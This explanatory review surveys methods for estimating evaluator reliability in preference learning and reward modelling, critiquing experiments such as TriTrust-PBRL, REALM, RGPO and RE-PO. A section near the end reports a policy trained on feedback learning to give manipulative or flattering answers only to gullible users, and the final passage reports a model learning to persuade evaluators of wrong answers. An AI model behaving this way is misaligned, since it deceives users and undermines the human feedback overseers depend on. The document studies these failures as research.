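All three terms are average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 10 and the student differs from the teacher by 3, the student's error is at most 7. The student improves because it cannot reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes. But a student can easily reproduce a preference for long answers. It then agrees with the teacher completely, so the last term is zero and the formula does not guarantee any improvement. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies how training produces such gains in small reward models, starting from the idea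 that a weak teacher brings out knowledge the student already has. That knowledge came from human-written text, so it may include the same misconceptions as the evaluators' votes.

### Labels come from people too

One objection is that a labelled example is only another person's judgement, given a higher status. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that preference judgements usually have no true label. For the same reason, Steinhardt and colleagues avoided control questions and relied on the manager's own ratings, which may contain random errors. Their theorem defines a reliable rater as one who ranks items much as the manager does.

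Random mistakes in the labels do little harm. Suppose the person who labels comparisons is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the evaluators. If the three evaluators all agree with one of these labels, the odds that they are usually right are about 8 to 1, instead of the 54 to 1 that an error-free label would give. A few more labels make up the difference. An evaluator whose true accuracy is 90% will match the labels 82% of the time, and a developer who knows how often the labels are wrong can correct for this.

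Mistakes that the labeller shares with the evaluators are more serious. If the labeller also judges answers by length, evaluators 1 and 2 get perfect scores no matter how many labels there are. A label's value therefore depends less on the labeller's seniority than on whether the labeller's mistakes have different causes from the evaluators'. For example, a biopsy result doesn't depend on how a region looks in a scan, and a record of who held office doesn't depend on how confidently an answer is written. An expert with an hour and the source documents is less likely to accept a persuasive wrong answer than someone with three minutes, but an expert who skims the same two answers under the same conditions as the evaluators adds much less.

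Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more radical response, treating no feedback as perfect. He compares the problem to learning a language. Native speakers make mistakes, nobody can state all the rules of grammar, and no dictionary or body of text is always right, yet children learn to tell correct usage from mistakes. Each source provides evidence about correct usage, and a learner can correct errors in one source by using the others.

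Demski sets several requirements for a machine that could learn this way. People should be able to say how sure they are of their feedback. The learner should be able to reinterpret old feedback as it understands people better, for example by deciding that an approving vote was a reaction to the answer's length. People should be able to criticise the learner's reasoning as well as its answers. Since people may also be wrong about how to interpret feedback, the learner has to be able to revise its rules of interpretation, and its rules for revising those rules. People can't give feedback on endless levels of rules, so lessons from one level must carry over to the others.

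This would let votes overturn a label. Suppose a label is right 99% of the time, and the three evaluators with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% all vote against it. Their votes give odds of 54 to 1 against the label, so it is still more likely right than wrong, by 99 to 54. If a fourth evaluator with 80% accuracy also votes against it, the odds become 216 to 99 that the label is wrong. This would help catch errors in a set of control questions. But the calculation assumes that the evaluators' mistakes are independent, and if all four share a misconception, they will overturn a correct label.

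If the learner also has to estimate how much to trust the labels, the sign ambiguity returns, because the labels can now be reversed along with the evaluators and the scores. The learner's starting beliefs set the odds between the original solution and the reversed one, and further data doesn't change them. If the learner starts out 99% sure that the labels are usually right, it will stay 99% sure that the original solution is the correct one of the pair. It can discover that a particular label is wrong, but not that the labels are usually wrong.

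Treating feedback as imperfect thus moves the crucial assumption from the labels to the learner's starting beliefs. Demski accepts this, writing that a learner with the right starting beliefs can in principle learn without a perfect standard, and that those beliefs could largely come from people. They could not come entirely from people, because people don't fully endorse their own reactions. Demski's first formal design fell short of his requirements because its rule for turning feedback into changes was fixed in advance. A commentator on the proposal doubted that people can give good feedback about very abstract levels of reasoning, where they miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case.

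Demski's own standard for success is a system that nobody could expect to improve on, because anyone who could say what a better one would do differently could tell the system, which would then take it into account. This defines "good" without referring to a correct answer or a final authority, but it depends on somebody noticing each mistake. If everyone who gives feedback prefers longer answers without realising it, nobody will object, and the preference will remain until evidence that doesn't depend on their judgement contradicts it.

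## Experiments with simulated evaluators

Simulated evaluators let developers check a trust estimate against an evaluator's true reliability, which they never observe directly in real people. The experimenter invents a true reward, programs evaluators to judge outputs with a chosen reliability, and gives the learner only their judgements. The experimenter then compares the learned scores with the true reward, and the learned trust values with the programmed reliabilities.

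The programmed errors usually follow the same formula that the learner assumes. Success therefore shows that a method works if people's errors follow that formula, but not whether they do. Failure is more informative, because a method that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to do better when they don't.

### Finding the right direction

Before training any robots, Hosseini and colleagues tested TriTrust-PBRL, their method with one trust parameter per evaluator, on 500 artificial movements. Each movement lasts 50 time steps, and 16 numbers describe each step. The learner is given the form of the true reward function and only has to find its 16 hidden weights. Four evaluators compare 256 pairs each, and no two judge the same movement. Reliable evaluators have a true trust parameter of 1, random ones 0 and reversed ones −1. Even reliable evaluators, simulated with the Bradley–Terry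 formula, choose the better movement only about 72% of the time, because the two movements in most pairs have fairly similar rewards.

A run counts as correct if the correlation between the learned and true rewards is above 0.5. The table gives the share of correct runs out of 200, for scores that start at zero and for random starting scores of two sizes. At size 1.4, two movements typically start 1.4 points apart, about as far apart as their true rewards. The results for size 0.5 come from a separate series of runs.

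| Pool | Zero start | Random start, size 0.5 | Random start, size 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 98.5% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 5% | 62.5% |

When trust started at zero, the learner followed the larger group of evaluators every time, whether that group was right or wrong. With three reliable evaluators and one reversed one, average trust was 0.84 for the reliable evaluators and −0.84 for the reversed one. Trust in a random evaluator ended close to zero.

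The results from the large random start are harder to explain. Hosseini and colleagues argue that random scores favour whichever evaluators happen to agree with them. That would make the outcome roughly a matter of chance, but the learner did much worse than chance when most evaluators were reliable. Their published settings suggest a further cause. Every trust value starts at 0.01 and is divided by the largest value, which scales it to 1 but also makes the trust update a hundred times as sensitive. Random scores are almost unrelated to the votes, so the first update lowers everyone's trust. By a rough calculation, the average drop is about 0.04 when scores start 1.4 apart. This takes all four trust values below zero, and the learner then treats everyone's votes as reversed. When scores start 0.5 apart, the drop is about 0.007 and trust stays positive. This would also explain why the large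 random start worked better when most evaluators really were reversed.

If so, the failures are due as much to the size of one training step as to the sign ambiguity. The practical danger also looks smaller than the last column suggests, since Hosseini and colleagues estimate that an ordinary network starts with differences of roughly 0.25 to 0.5. At a difference of 0.5, 92% of runs were correct in the least favourable pool they tried that had a reliable majority (two reliable evaluators, one random and one reversed).

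The next experiment covered all 66 ways of dividing ten evaluators into reliable, random and reversed, with 100 runs of each. When learning started from zero, about 99% of runs were correct if reliable evaluators outnumbered reversed ones. This fell to about half when the two groups were the same size, and the learner chose the wrong direction when reversed evaluators were in the majority. Random evaluators made little difference unless there were many of them and the other two groups were close in size. When learning started from large random values, about 57% of runs with a reliable majority were correct.

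Real evaluators are unlikely to be perfectly reversed, so Hosseini and colleagues also weakened the reversed evaluator in the pool of four. An evaluator with a programmed value of −0.5 or −0.25 got a negative trust value of matching strength. One who reversed half of their votes got a value near zero, and one who reversed a quarter got a slightly positive value, since that evaluator is still right more often than wrong. All these runs were correct when the trust values started at zero. Because a single trust value measures an evaluator's average tendency, it can't distinguish someone who is always slightly unsure from someone who is usually careful and sometimes malicious.

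### Training robots on the learned reward

In the next experiments, four evaluators judged separate pairs of movements. The reward model shaped the movements they compared next, so errors could build on one another. Hosseini and colleagues added TriTrust-PBRL to PEBBLE, an existing method that alternates between collecting comparisons, updating the reward model and training a simulated robot. They compared the result with ordinary PEBBLE, which trusts everyone equally, and with RIME and MCP, which guard against bad comparisons without using information about who made them. They also trained a policy on the true reward as a benchmark for the best achievable result.

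With three reliable evaluators and one reversed evaluator, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time on Sweep-Into, a robot arm task, and the policy trained on the true reward succeeded 100% of the time. RIME succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and PEBBLE and MCP almost never succeeded. On Cheetah-Run, a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best of the other methods scored 570. When the fourth evaluator was random instead of reversed, every method learned something on Sweep-Into, and TriTrust-PBRL's advantage shrank.

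One reversed evaluator in four could ruin ordinary PEBBLE even though most votes still favour the better movement and pooled scores should rank the movements correctly. Reversed votes shrink the differences between scores, and a weak reward may never lead the robot to the rare movements that complete the task. Hosseini and colleagues similarly suggest that correcting the reward early keeps the policy from drifting into behaviour it can't easily recover from. They also acknowledge that RIME and MCP were not designed for consistently reversed evaluators.

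In a walking task with 500 comparisons, a pool of two reliable, two random and one reversed evaluator reached a score of 533, compared with 263 when another random evaluator replaced the reversed one. A reversed evaluator should help more than a random one, because its votes carry information that random votes lack. However, this advantage was the largest of four such comparisons between pools. The average advantage at 500 comparisons was 98 points across all four but only about 41 across the other three, and in one of the four the reversed evaluator did not help. The advantage had almost disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. When reversed evaluators dominated the pool, extra comparisons brought no similar improvement.

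On the same task, Hosseini and colleagues tested their method with parts removed or replaced. The full method reached about 950. Without the weight that further reduces the influence of evaluators with low trust, the score levelled off at around 550, because the two random evaluators still affected the reward. A version they call Dawid–Skene keeps the reward network but replaces the scaled model with the flip model. It scored about 400 at a point in training where the full method was above 800, later levelled off at about 850, and fell to about 700 near the end.

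This result can't show which formula describes people better. The five evaluators were fully reliable, fully reversed or random, and in those three cases the flip model and the scaled model give identical probabilities. The difference must therefore come from how training proceeds under each formula. Distinguishing the formulas would require evaluators of intermediate reliability.

Some related methods ask several people about the same pair. One is *Crowd-PrefRL*, which Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern published in 2024. According to Hosseini and colleagues, every simulated user in its tests judged every pair before the learner combined their answers. The method can also detect groups with a minority viewpoint.

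### Learning whom to trust from one label per question

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, applied the same idea to language models. REALM does not train a reward model. It fine-tunes a language model directly to answer multiple-choice questions, using labels from evaluators of unknown reliability, and learns one expertise value e for each evaluator along the way. Quality here means the correct answer, and evaluators choose an answer instead of comparing two outputs. For a question with K possible answers, the method assumes:

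P(evaluator chooses an answer) = e × (model's probability for that answer) + (1 − e) / K

An evaluator with e = 1 chooses each answer with the probability the model gives it, and one with e = 0 guesses at random. If there are four answers and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9, an evaluator with e = 0.8 should choose the right answer 77% of the time, and one with e = 0.1 only 32% of the time. When an evaluator's labels match the model's predictions, e rises and the model learns more from that evaluator's other labels.

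In the main simulations, three evaluators labelled separate questions, so the learner could not compare their answers directly. In the hardest pool, one evaluator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. The table shows the expertise values that REALM learned for this pool.

| Dataset | Answers per question | Evaluator who is right 90% of the time | Evaluators who are right 10% of the time |
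|---|---|---|---|
| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.90 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| ARC | 4 | 0.96 | 0.26, 0.25 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.84 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.98 | 0.20, 0.03 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.28 | 0.00, 0.00 |

REALM ranked the evaluators correctly on all five datasets in each of the three pools that Ghiasvand and colleagues tried. In pools of five and ten evaluators with graded reliability, the rank correlation between true and learned values was between 0.82 and 1.00. The learned values are less dependable than the rankings. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical situations, REALM gave the reliable evaluator a value of only 0.28.

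The formula accounts for part of the gap. An evaluator who is right 90% of the time on two-way questions should have e = 0.8, since the remaining 0.2 represents guesses and half of those are right. But the estimate of 0.28 is still far too low, because it implies being right only 64% of the time. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that informed answers and guesses are hardest to tell apart when there are only two choices. A guesser gets half of these questions right, compared with a fifth when there are five choices. This is a serious limitation for reward models, because every comparison is a two-way choice.

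PIQA also differs from the other datasets in having only two possible answers per question. An evaluator who is right 10% of the time therefore usually picks the wrong answer. Ghiasvand and colleagues overlook this and describe such evaluators as nearly random. The learner could get good labels by flipping theirs, but REALM can't do so, because e never falls below zero. In the hardest pool, about 63% of the PIQA labels were wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning on these labels brought the largest model's accuracy down to 26%, while REALM reached 76%, close to the 78% that correct labels would have given.

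REALM thus learned to agree with one reliable evaluator rather than two reversed ones, which a learner with no prior knowledge would probably not have done. REALM likely did so because the language model already contained some knowledge of the physical world, so its first predictions agreed with the reliable evaluator more often than with the others. This knowledge determined the sign, much as a few labelled examples would. But it was not enough for the medium-sized model with one reliable evaluator and nine reversed ones, where accuracy was 44%, worse than guessing.

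The result also depended on the learning rate for the expertise values. For the medium-sized model on PIQA, accuracy was about 40% at rates of 0.1 or less and about 66% at a rate of 0.5. At the lower rates, the model learned the wrong labels before the expertise values could change. A developer without any known answers could not easily notice this.

Ghiasvand and colleagues report that in the hardest pool, the average advantage over ordinary fine-tuning grows with model size, from 6.7 points for the smallest model to 17.3 for the largest. Most of this growth comes from PIQA, where the largest model gained 50 points. Without PIQA, the averages from smallest to largest model are 8.0, 8.3 and 9.0 points, which is only weak evidence that larger models benefit more.

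In a separate comparison, all three evaluators labelled every question, so Dawid and Skene's method could combine their labels before fine-tuning. In the hardest pool, the model trained on the combined labels got 19% of OpenBookQA questions right, less than the 25% expected from guessing, while REALM got 57%. The two unreliable evaluators had pulled the consensus towards wrong answers. Dawid and Skene's method uses only the labels, whereas REALM also uses the language model's prior knowledge about the questions. When the evaluators' reliability ranged more evenly from 90% to 10%, Dawid and Skene's method did better than REALM early in training on four of the five datasets, but after ten times as much training REALM was ahead on four of the five.

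### Reliability that varies by subject

So far, every evaluator has had one fixed reliability. Suppose instead that an evaluator has a trust parameter of 1 on politics and 0 on cookery, and judges equal numbers of comparisons in each, all with a reward difference of 1. They choose the better answer 73% of the time on politics and 50% on cookery, or 62% overall. A learner that fits one trust parameter per person will estimate it at about 0.47. It then gives too little weight to the votes on politics and still learns from the random votes on cookery.

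Two projects made the trust parameter depend on what the evaluator is judging. According to Hosseini and colleagues, *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) used a version of PEBBLE in which each simulated evaluator's expertise depended on the context. Its methods received the expertise as a known function, and the paper left estimating it from feedback for later work.

*Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (Czempin, Freedman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns a neural reward and each evaluator's expertise together from a fixed collection of comparisons. Expertise can change with the situation, but in the main setting it can't be negative. This removes the sign ambiguity if nobody votes in reverse, but it also prevents the method from using reversed votes. The method still uses known answers, because the researchers test versions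 of the trained model on a trusted subset of the data to choose which one to keep.

REALM can handle varying expertise more simply, by learning a separate trust value for each evaluator on each dataset. In a simulation with three datasets, each evaluator was right 90% of the time on one dataset and 10% of the time on the other two, so no evaluator was reliable or unreliable on all three. The largest model answered 61% of questions correctly with REALM and 55% with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 65% when it trained on correct labels. The learner knew which dataset each question belonged to. Chatbot conversations don't come sorted by subject, so a developer would have to define the subjects before estimating anyone's expertise in them. Narrower subjects describe people's expertise better but leave fewer votes for estimating each trust value, and even 100 evaluators and 20 subjects require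 2,000 values.

### Choosing whom to ask

A developer who knows each evaluator's reliability still has to decide who should judge each comparison. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that the most reliable evaluator is not always the best choice. Suppose A is slightly better than B. An evaluator who never makes mistakes will always choose A, which reveals the order but not the size of the difference. An evaluator who sometimes confuses outputs of similar quality will occasionally choose B, and the learner can infer from these mistakes that the difference is small.

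A standard formula from statistics makes this precise. If p is the probability that an evaluator with trust parameter α chooses the better output, then the information in one vote about the reward difference is:

information = α² · p · (1 − p)

A higher α makes the vote more sensitive to the reward difference, but it also brings p close to 1, and a vote with an almost certain result gives little information. For a difference of 2, the two effects balance as follows.

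| Trust parameter α | Chooses the better output | Information per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.049 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 1.2 | 92% | 0.110 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.071 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.005 |

Estimating the difference to within about half a point would take roughly 40 votes from the evaluator with α = 1 and roughly 750 from the evaluator with α = 4. For a difference of any size, the most informative evaluator chooses the better output about 92% of the time.

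A system that chooses between mixtures of outcomes needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how they rank. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2026) gives the example of a program that recommends conferences to a student. Application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, so its average relevance is 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, so its average is 5.6. If application papers had a relevance of 6 instead, the three kinds of paper would rank the same, but the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be the better choice.

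Barnett and colleagues built an algorithm that, before each comparison, calculates which evaluator's answer it expects to improve its estimate most. They tested it in a simulation where it had to learn people's taste in restaurants, based on cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant was vegan-friendly. The 21 evaluators had trust parameters (α) evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and each of the 100 runs had 100 comparisons. The algorithm learned the true preferences more accurately than always asking the most reliable evaluator, always asking one with α = 1, or asking at random. It started with highly reliable evaluators, who are best at showing which of two restaurants is better, and moved to less reliable ones as the remaining uncertainty came to be about how much better.

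Freedman and colleagues also had the program decide when to ask. In their version of the conference example, asking a professor takes up a day on which the program could have recommended a conference. One of the three available professors answered at random, one had α = 0.01 and one had α = 50. Across 20 versions of the task, their planning algorithm earned more than programs that explored for the first 50, 100 or 200 days and then stopped learning. When the algorithm could decide when to ask but got a random professor, it ended up recommending all three conferences about equally often.

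The simpler programs may have done worse partly because Freedman and colleagues had them rely on the professor with α = 0.01, who picks an application paper over a theory paper only about 52% of the time in the example. By the formula above, estimating a relevance difference to within a point would take around 40,000 of this professor's answers, but each run lasted only 1,000 days. The comparison with a randomly assigned professor is better evidence that choosing whom to ask is useful.

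Mistakes can be used to measure differences only if they follow the formula. Suppose an evaluator has α = 1 but clicks the wrong button 8% of the time, no matter how easy the pair is. When the true difference is very large, they will choose the better output about 92% of the time, and a learner that assumes the scaled model will estimate the difference at about 2.4. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic biases and changes in an evaluator's reliability across situations. They also assume the learner knows each α in advance. Freedman and colleagues propose a way to estimate it from people's preferences, but any error in that estimate would affect both whom the algorithm asks and how it interprets the answers.

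### When the policy learns who is gullible

These experiments treat the evaluators' reliability as independent of the policy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where it is not, in which a policy trained on simulated users' feedback learned to single out the gullible ones.

A trust parameter would have difficulty catching a policy that targets gullible users. Suppose one user in fifty approves of flattering or manipulative answers, and the policy gives such answers only to those users. The other 49 see ordinary answers and rate them accurately, so their votes never contradict the approvals. Trust estimates rely on evaluators judging the same or similar outputs, and here the two groups judge different ones.

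Average ratings would not reveal the problem either. If the gullible users' approval rose from 60% to 100%, the average across all users would rise by less than one percentage point. A developer could have other evaluators rate some of the answers each user sees and compare the ratings. This would require extra judgements, and it would only work if the same answers didn't persuade the other evaluators.

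### Errors that the formula does not describe

A few simulations deliberately break the learner's assumptions. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested two kinds of error besides random guessing. In the first, every evaluator's wrong answers tended to fall on the option listed after the right one, and REALM's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning stayed about the same. In the second, each evaluator's wrong answers always fell a fixed number of places after the right one, and that number differed for each evaluator. This reduced REALM's average advantage from 10.5 points to 5.1 for the medium-sized model in the hardest pool.

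The drop is probably weak evidence about the effect of systematic errors. Under the published rule, the second evaluator errs by choosing the answer two places after the right one. PIQA questions have only two answers, so counting two places leads back to the right answer, and the second evaluator would always be correct whatever reliability the researchers assigned. Consistent with this, ordinary fine-tuning reached exactly the same accuracy on PIQA in all three pools. The third evaluator would likewise always be correct on PubMedQA, which has three answers per question. On the other three datasets, where the rule works as intended, REALM's average advantage was 7.1 points with systematic errors and 7.3 with random ones.

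Even where the rule works, these errors differ from the shared error that matters most for reward models, which is following an easily learned feature such as length. To copy an evaluator who always chooses the option after the right one, a network must first learn the right answer, which it doesn't need to do to copy a preference for longer answers. None of the experiments with TriTrust-PBRL, REALM or the choice of evaluators included a group who followed an easily learned feature, although trust estimates should fail most badly with such a group.

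The size of the benefit in a simulation also depends heavily on the pool of evaluators that the experimenter designs. With simulated evaluators, REALM gained up to 50 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested it on labels from real crowd workers, using three datasets about personal attacks, toxic comments and film reviews, and it beat the best alternative by 0.7 to 7.7 points. They had selected the workers who agreed most and least with the known answers, so the benefit would probably be smaller with an ordinary pool. REALM made no real difference on a fourth dataset, in which trained raters of similar quality had labelled emotions.

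## Experiments with judgements from real people

Real evaluators have no programmed reliabilities to check the trust estimates against, and most questions that people ask chatbots have no agreed right answer. Researchers therefore judge a method by training one model on the judgements as collected and another on the judgements after the method has weighted or corrected them, then comparing the two models' answers.

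Another AI model usually judges which answers are better. In AlpacaEval 2, a common benchmark, an AI judge compares the model's answers to 805 everyday instructions with answers from GPT-4. The judge tends to favour longer answers, so the benchmark reports both a raw and a length-controlled win rate. Arena-Hard works in much the same way with 500 harder questions. A higher win rate shows that a method has moved a model closer to the judge's preferences, but the answers aren't necessarily more accurate, because AI judges and human evaluators may overrate the same kinds of answer.

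### Inferring reliability from several votes

Huang and colleagues tested their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), on two public datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, each with four votes from a pool of 227 evaluators, some of them subject experts. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons.

RGPO starts with Dawid and Skene's EM algorithm, which estimates each evaluator's reliability and decides whether A is better, B is better or the two tie. It discards the ties and trains the policy on the remaining pairs with DPO or a similar method. Pairs on which reliable evaluators agree get more weight. If P is the share of votes for one answer, with each vote counted in proportion to the voter's reliability, then:

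s = 1 + P · log₂ P + (1 − P) · log₂ (1 − P)

weight = (tanh(s) + 1) / 2

The agreement score s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. With equally reliable evaluators, the formula gives a 5-to-0 vote a weight of 0.88 and a 3-to-2 vote a weight of 0.51. The contested pair no longer counts as much as the unanimous one, but it still has more than half the influence.

When every vote counted equally, 12% of comparisons were ties in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. RGPO raised this to 29% on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2. RGPO therefore trained on 7,424 MultiPref pairs, 19% fewer than the 9,177 that ordinary DPO used. Huang and colleagues credit RGPO with making each pass through the data about 19% faster, which the smaller dataset explains almost exactly.

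They also removed parts of the method in turn. These are the win rates for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on MultiPref:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chatbot | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| DPO with equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without votes that evaluators marked as unsure | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without the EM step | 35.8% | 42.5% |
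| RGPO without the agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the EM step, and the agreement weights did not help without it. Dropping the votes that evaluators had marked as unsure or as guesses, only 4% of the total, achieved about half of the Arena-Hard gain. Huang and colleagues conclude from this comparison that RGPO does more than remove doubtful data. But RGPO removed far more data than the simple filter, so a fairer test would discard the same number of pairs according to the raw vote split.

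The gains are also small compared with the noise in the measurements. A win rate near 45% on 500 questions has a sampling error of about two points, though testing both models on the same questions reduces the error in their difference. Changing the steepness of the agreement weights moved the Arena-Hard win rate between 44.3% and 46.6%. The published default gave the highest figure, but all six settings beat ordinary DPO.

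Across two models, two datasets and three training methods, RGPO raised the Arena-Hard win rate in ten of twelve cases, and Huang and colleagues mark four of the gains as statistically significant. The largest gain, from 6.1% to 26.1%, came with SimPO, a DPO variant, on HelpSteer2. But the same chatbot won 36.9% before any of this training, so RGPO only reduced the damage from training. In the eight cases without SimPO, the average gain was 1.3 percentage points.

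### What the reliability scores measure

RGPO's reliability scores on MultiPref averaged 0.646, and most lay between 0.5 and 0.8. A few evaluators scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that these evaluators had judged very few pairs, so their low scores reflected a lack of evidence more than poor judgement. Excluding everyone with a low score would therefore mostly remove people who had judged few pairs.

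The average is also hard to interpret because the score penalises evaluators who rarely call ties. A typical score of 0.65 could come from a mediocre evaluator or from an excellent one who rarely calls ties.

HelpSteer2 doesn't record who made each judgement, so Huang and colleagues treated each judgement's position in the data as if it were a person. This gave them six stand-in evaluators for an unknown number of people. The stand-ins' estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. Some positions also had consistently higher scores or wider gaps between the two answers' scores, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the stand-ins reflect real differences.

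The positions seem to differ, but that doesn't mean each one corresponds to a particular person. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later extension of the dataset in which three to five people judged each pair. If the original ratings were collected in a similar way, the later positions exist only for some pairs. People might have disagreed more than usual about those pairs, which would make the later positions look unreliable no matter who filled them.

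### Learning trust from the policy's own predictions

RGPO needs several votes on each pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, avoid this by comparing each vote with the policy's own prediction. Their method uses the flip model, with η as the probability that an evaluator reports the true preference. If the policy gives the chosen answer a probability p of being better, the probability that the vote is correct is:

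w = p·η / (p·η + (1 − p)·(1 − η))

Suppose η = 0.9. If the policy gives the chosen answer a 30% chance of being better, the vote is 79% likely to be correct. At 10%, the vote is 50% likely to be correct, and at 2%, 16% likely. The policy trains on the vote with weight w and on the reversed vote with weight 1 − w, so a vote that the policy rates as very unlikely mostly trains it toward the opposite preference. After each batch, the learner sets η to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the average w for that evaluator's votes in the batch.

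Cao and colleagues prove that η converges to an evaluator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1 if the policy's probabilities already match the true preferences. Such a policy would have nothing left to learn from evaluators. In practice, the method relies on the policy starting out with reasonable judgement, much as REALM relied on a language model's existing knowledge. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to treat wrong labels as reliable. They began with chatbots that already followed instructions well.

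RE-PO's largest reported improvement provides little evidence about human evaluators. The method raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral 7B, another small open model, from 28.5% to 35.5%. The comparisons came from a dataset built on AI feedback that didn't identify evaluators, so RE-PO treated every comparison as the work of one person. It could identify doubtful comparisons but couldn't learn which evaluators were reliable.

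That result also depended on the starting trust and how fast it was updated. The researchers tried eight combinations of these settings. The one they used in the main experiments gave 35.5%, a gain of 7 points, while the other seven averaged 31.3%, a gain of 2.8 points. Label smoothing, a simpler technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain, beat RE-PO in two of the eight pairings of model and training method.

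The MultiPref experiment is more relevant, because each of the 227 people had a separate trust value. Cao and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a second AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, to see whether the result depended on the choice of judge:

| Model | Judge | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Benchmark's usual judge | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Mistral 7B | DeepSeek | 30.2% | 32.9% |
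| Llama 3 8B | Benchmark's usual judge | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek | 36.3% | 40.4% |

The gains are about three to four points under both judges, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain them. A preference the judges share, such as for confident or well-organised answers, could still account for some of the gain.

RE-PO gave most of the 227 evaluators a reliability close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. RGPO put the average at 0.65 for the same pool. The two define reliability differently, since RE-PO has no category for ties, so the figures don't contradict each other. It isn't known which is closer to how often these people were right. RE-PO's values may also be too high if the policy has memorised some of its training votes.

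### Real judgements with known answers

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two datasets of human judgements that could be checked against known answers. In FaceAge, 4,091 crowd workers made 250,249 comparisons between photographs, choosing the older-looking person, and the researchers checked the ranking against the people's actual ages. In the other dataset, 624 workers compared 472 passages of text by reading difficulty, and the known answers were the passages' standard reading levels. The table shows how often each method ordered a pair correctly.

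| Method | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, everyone trusted equally | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| BARP, which models bias towards groups of items | 79.08% | 68.19% |
| Crowd-BT, which uses the flip model | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| BoRaEM, which uses the scaled model | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Learning which evaluators to trust improved the face ranking by 0.2 points and the reading ranking by 1.6 to 2 points. The gain on faces is probably so small because FaceAge already excluded workers who failed control questions, which showed two people with a large age gap, so few careless workers were left to discount.

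Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers to the real workers. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some gave the opposite of the right answer. As the spammers' share of the pool rose to 44%, the plain Bradley–Terry ranking got much worse, while BoRaEM and two other methods that estimate how much to trust each worker held up best. Such estimates may therefore be useful mainly as protection for developers who haven't screened their evaluators.

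On FaceAge, every method put about one pair in five in the wrong order, even though each photograph appeared in about 55 comparisons on average, which should cancel much of the random error. Many of those pairs must be people of nearly the same age, because a measure that penalises large mistakes more heavily gives 87% instead of 79%. But some people look much older or younger than they are, and most workers will misjudge them in the same direction. A worker who judges apparent age perfectly would be trusted most and still misjudge those people's real ages.

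### Errors that evaluators share

A single trust value per person can't correct a mistake that everyone makes on the same outputs. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, instead modifies the Bradley–Terry model to account for how well an evaluator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. The two can differ because evaluators may want accurate answers but lack the knowledge or time to recognise them. The paper was developed into a journal article on reliability-aware preference learning in 2025.

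Suppose people judge 100 comparisons in which the longer answer contains a factual error. In 30 of them, the evaluators know enough to spot the error and choose the accurate answer. In the other 70, they can't check, and they choose the longer one. Because the inaccurate answers win 70 to 30, ordinary training scores them 0.85 points higher. If the learner could identify the 70 comparisons that the evaluators couldn't check, it could set its trust in those votes to zero, and all the remaining votes would favour accuracy. This works even if every evaluator misses the same errors.

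Singhal and colleagues tested their adjustment in a setting where people were likely to give unreliable feedback. The resulting models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods. The researchers present the adjustment as a complement to asking people only easy questions, giving them an AI assistant or relying mainly on AI feedback. It is difficult to estimate how reliable people are on a particular kind of comparison. If everyone makes the same mistakes, the estimate can't be made from their votes and must come from labelled examples or some other knowledge of what people can judge.

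Wen and colleagues' model learned from an imperfect reward to persuade people of wrong answers. They also ran a version of the experiment with a perfect reward, which the model received only when it answered a reading question correctly or wrote a program that passed every test.

With the perfect reward, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the model learned to give the right answer but not to explain it well, so evaluators often said they were unsure. Wen and colleagues conclude that the imperfect reward caused the persuasion, since the perfect one had fewer side effects. The result also undermines approval as a measure of success, because an experimenter who looked only at approval would have concluded that the perfect reward was of little use.

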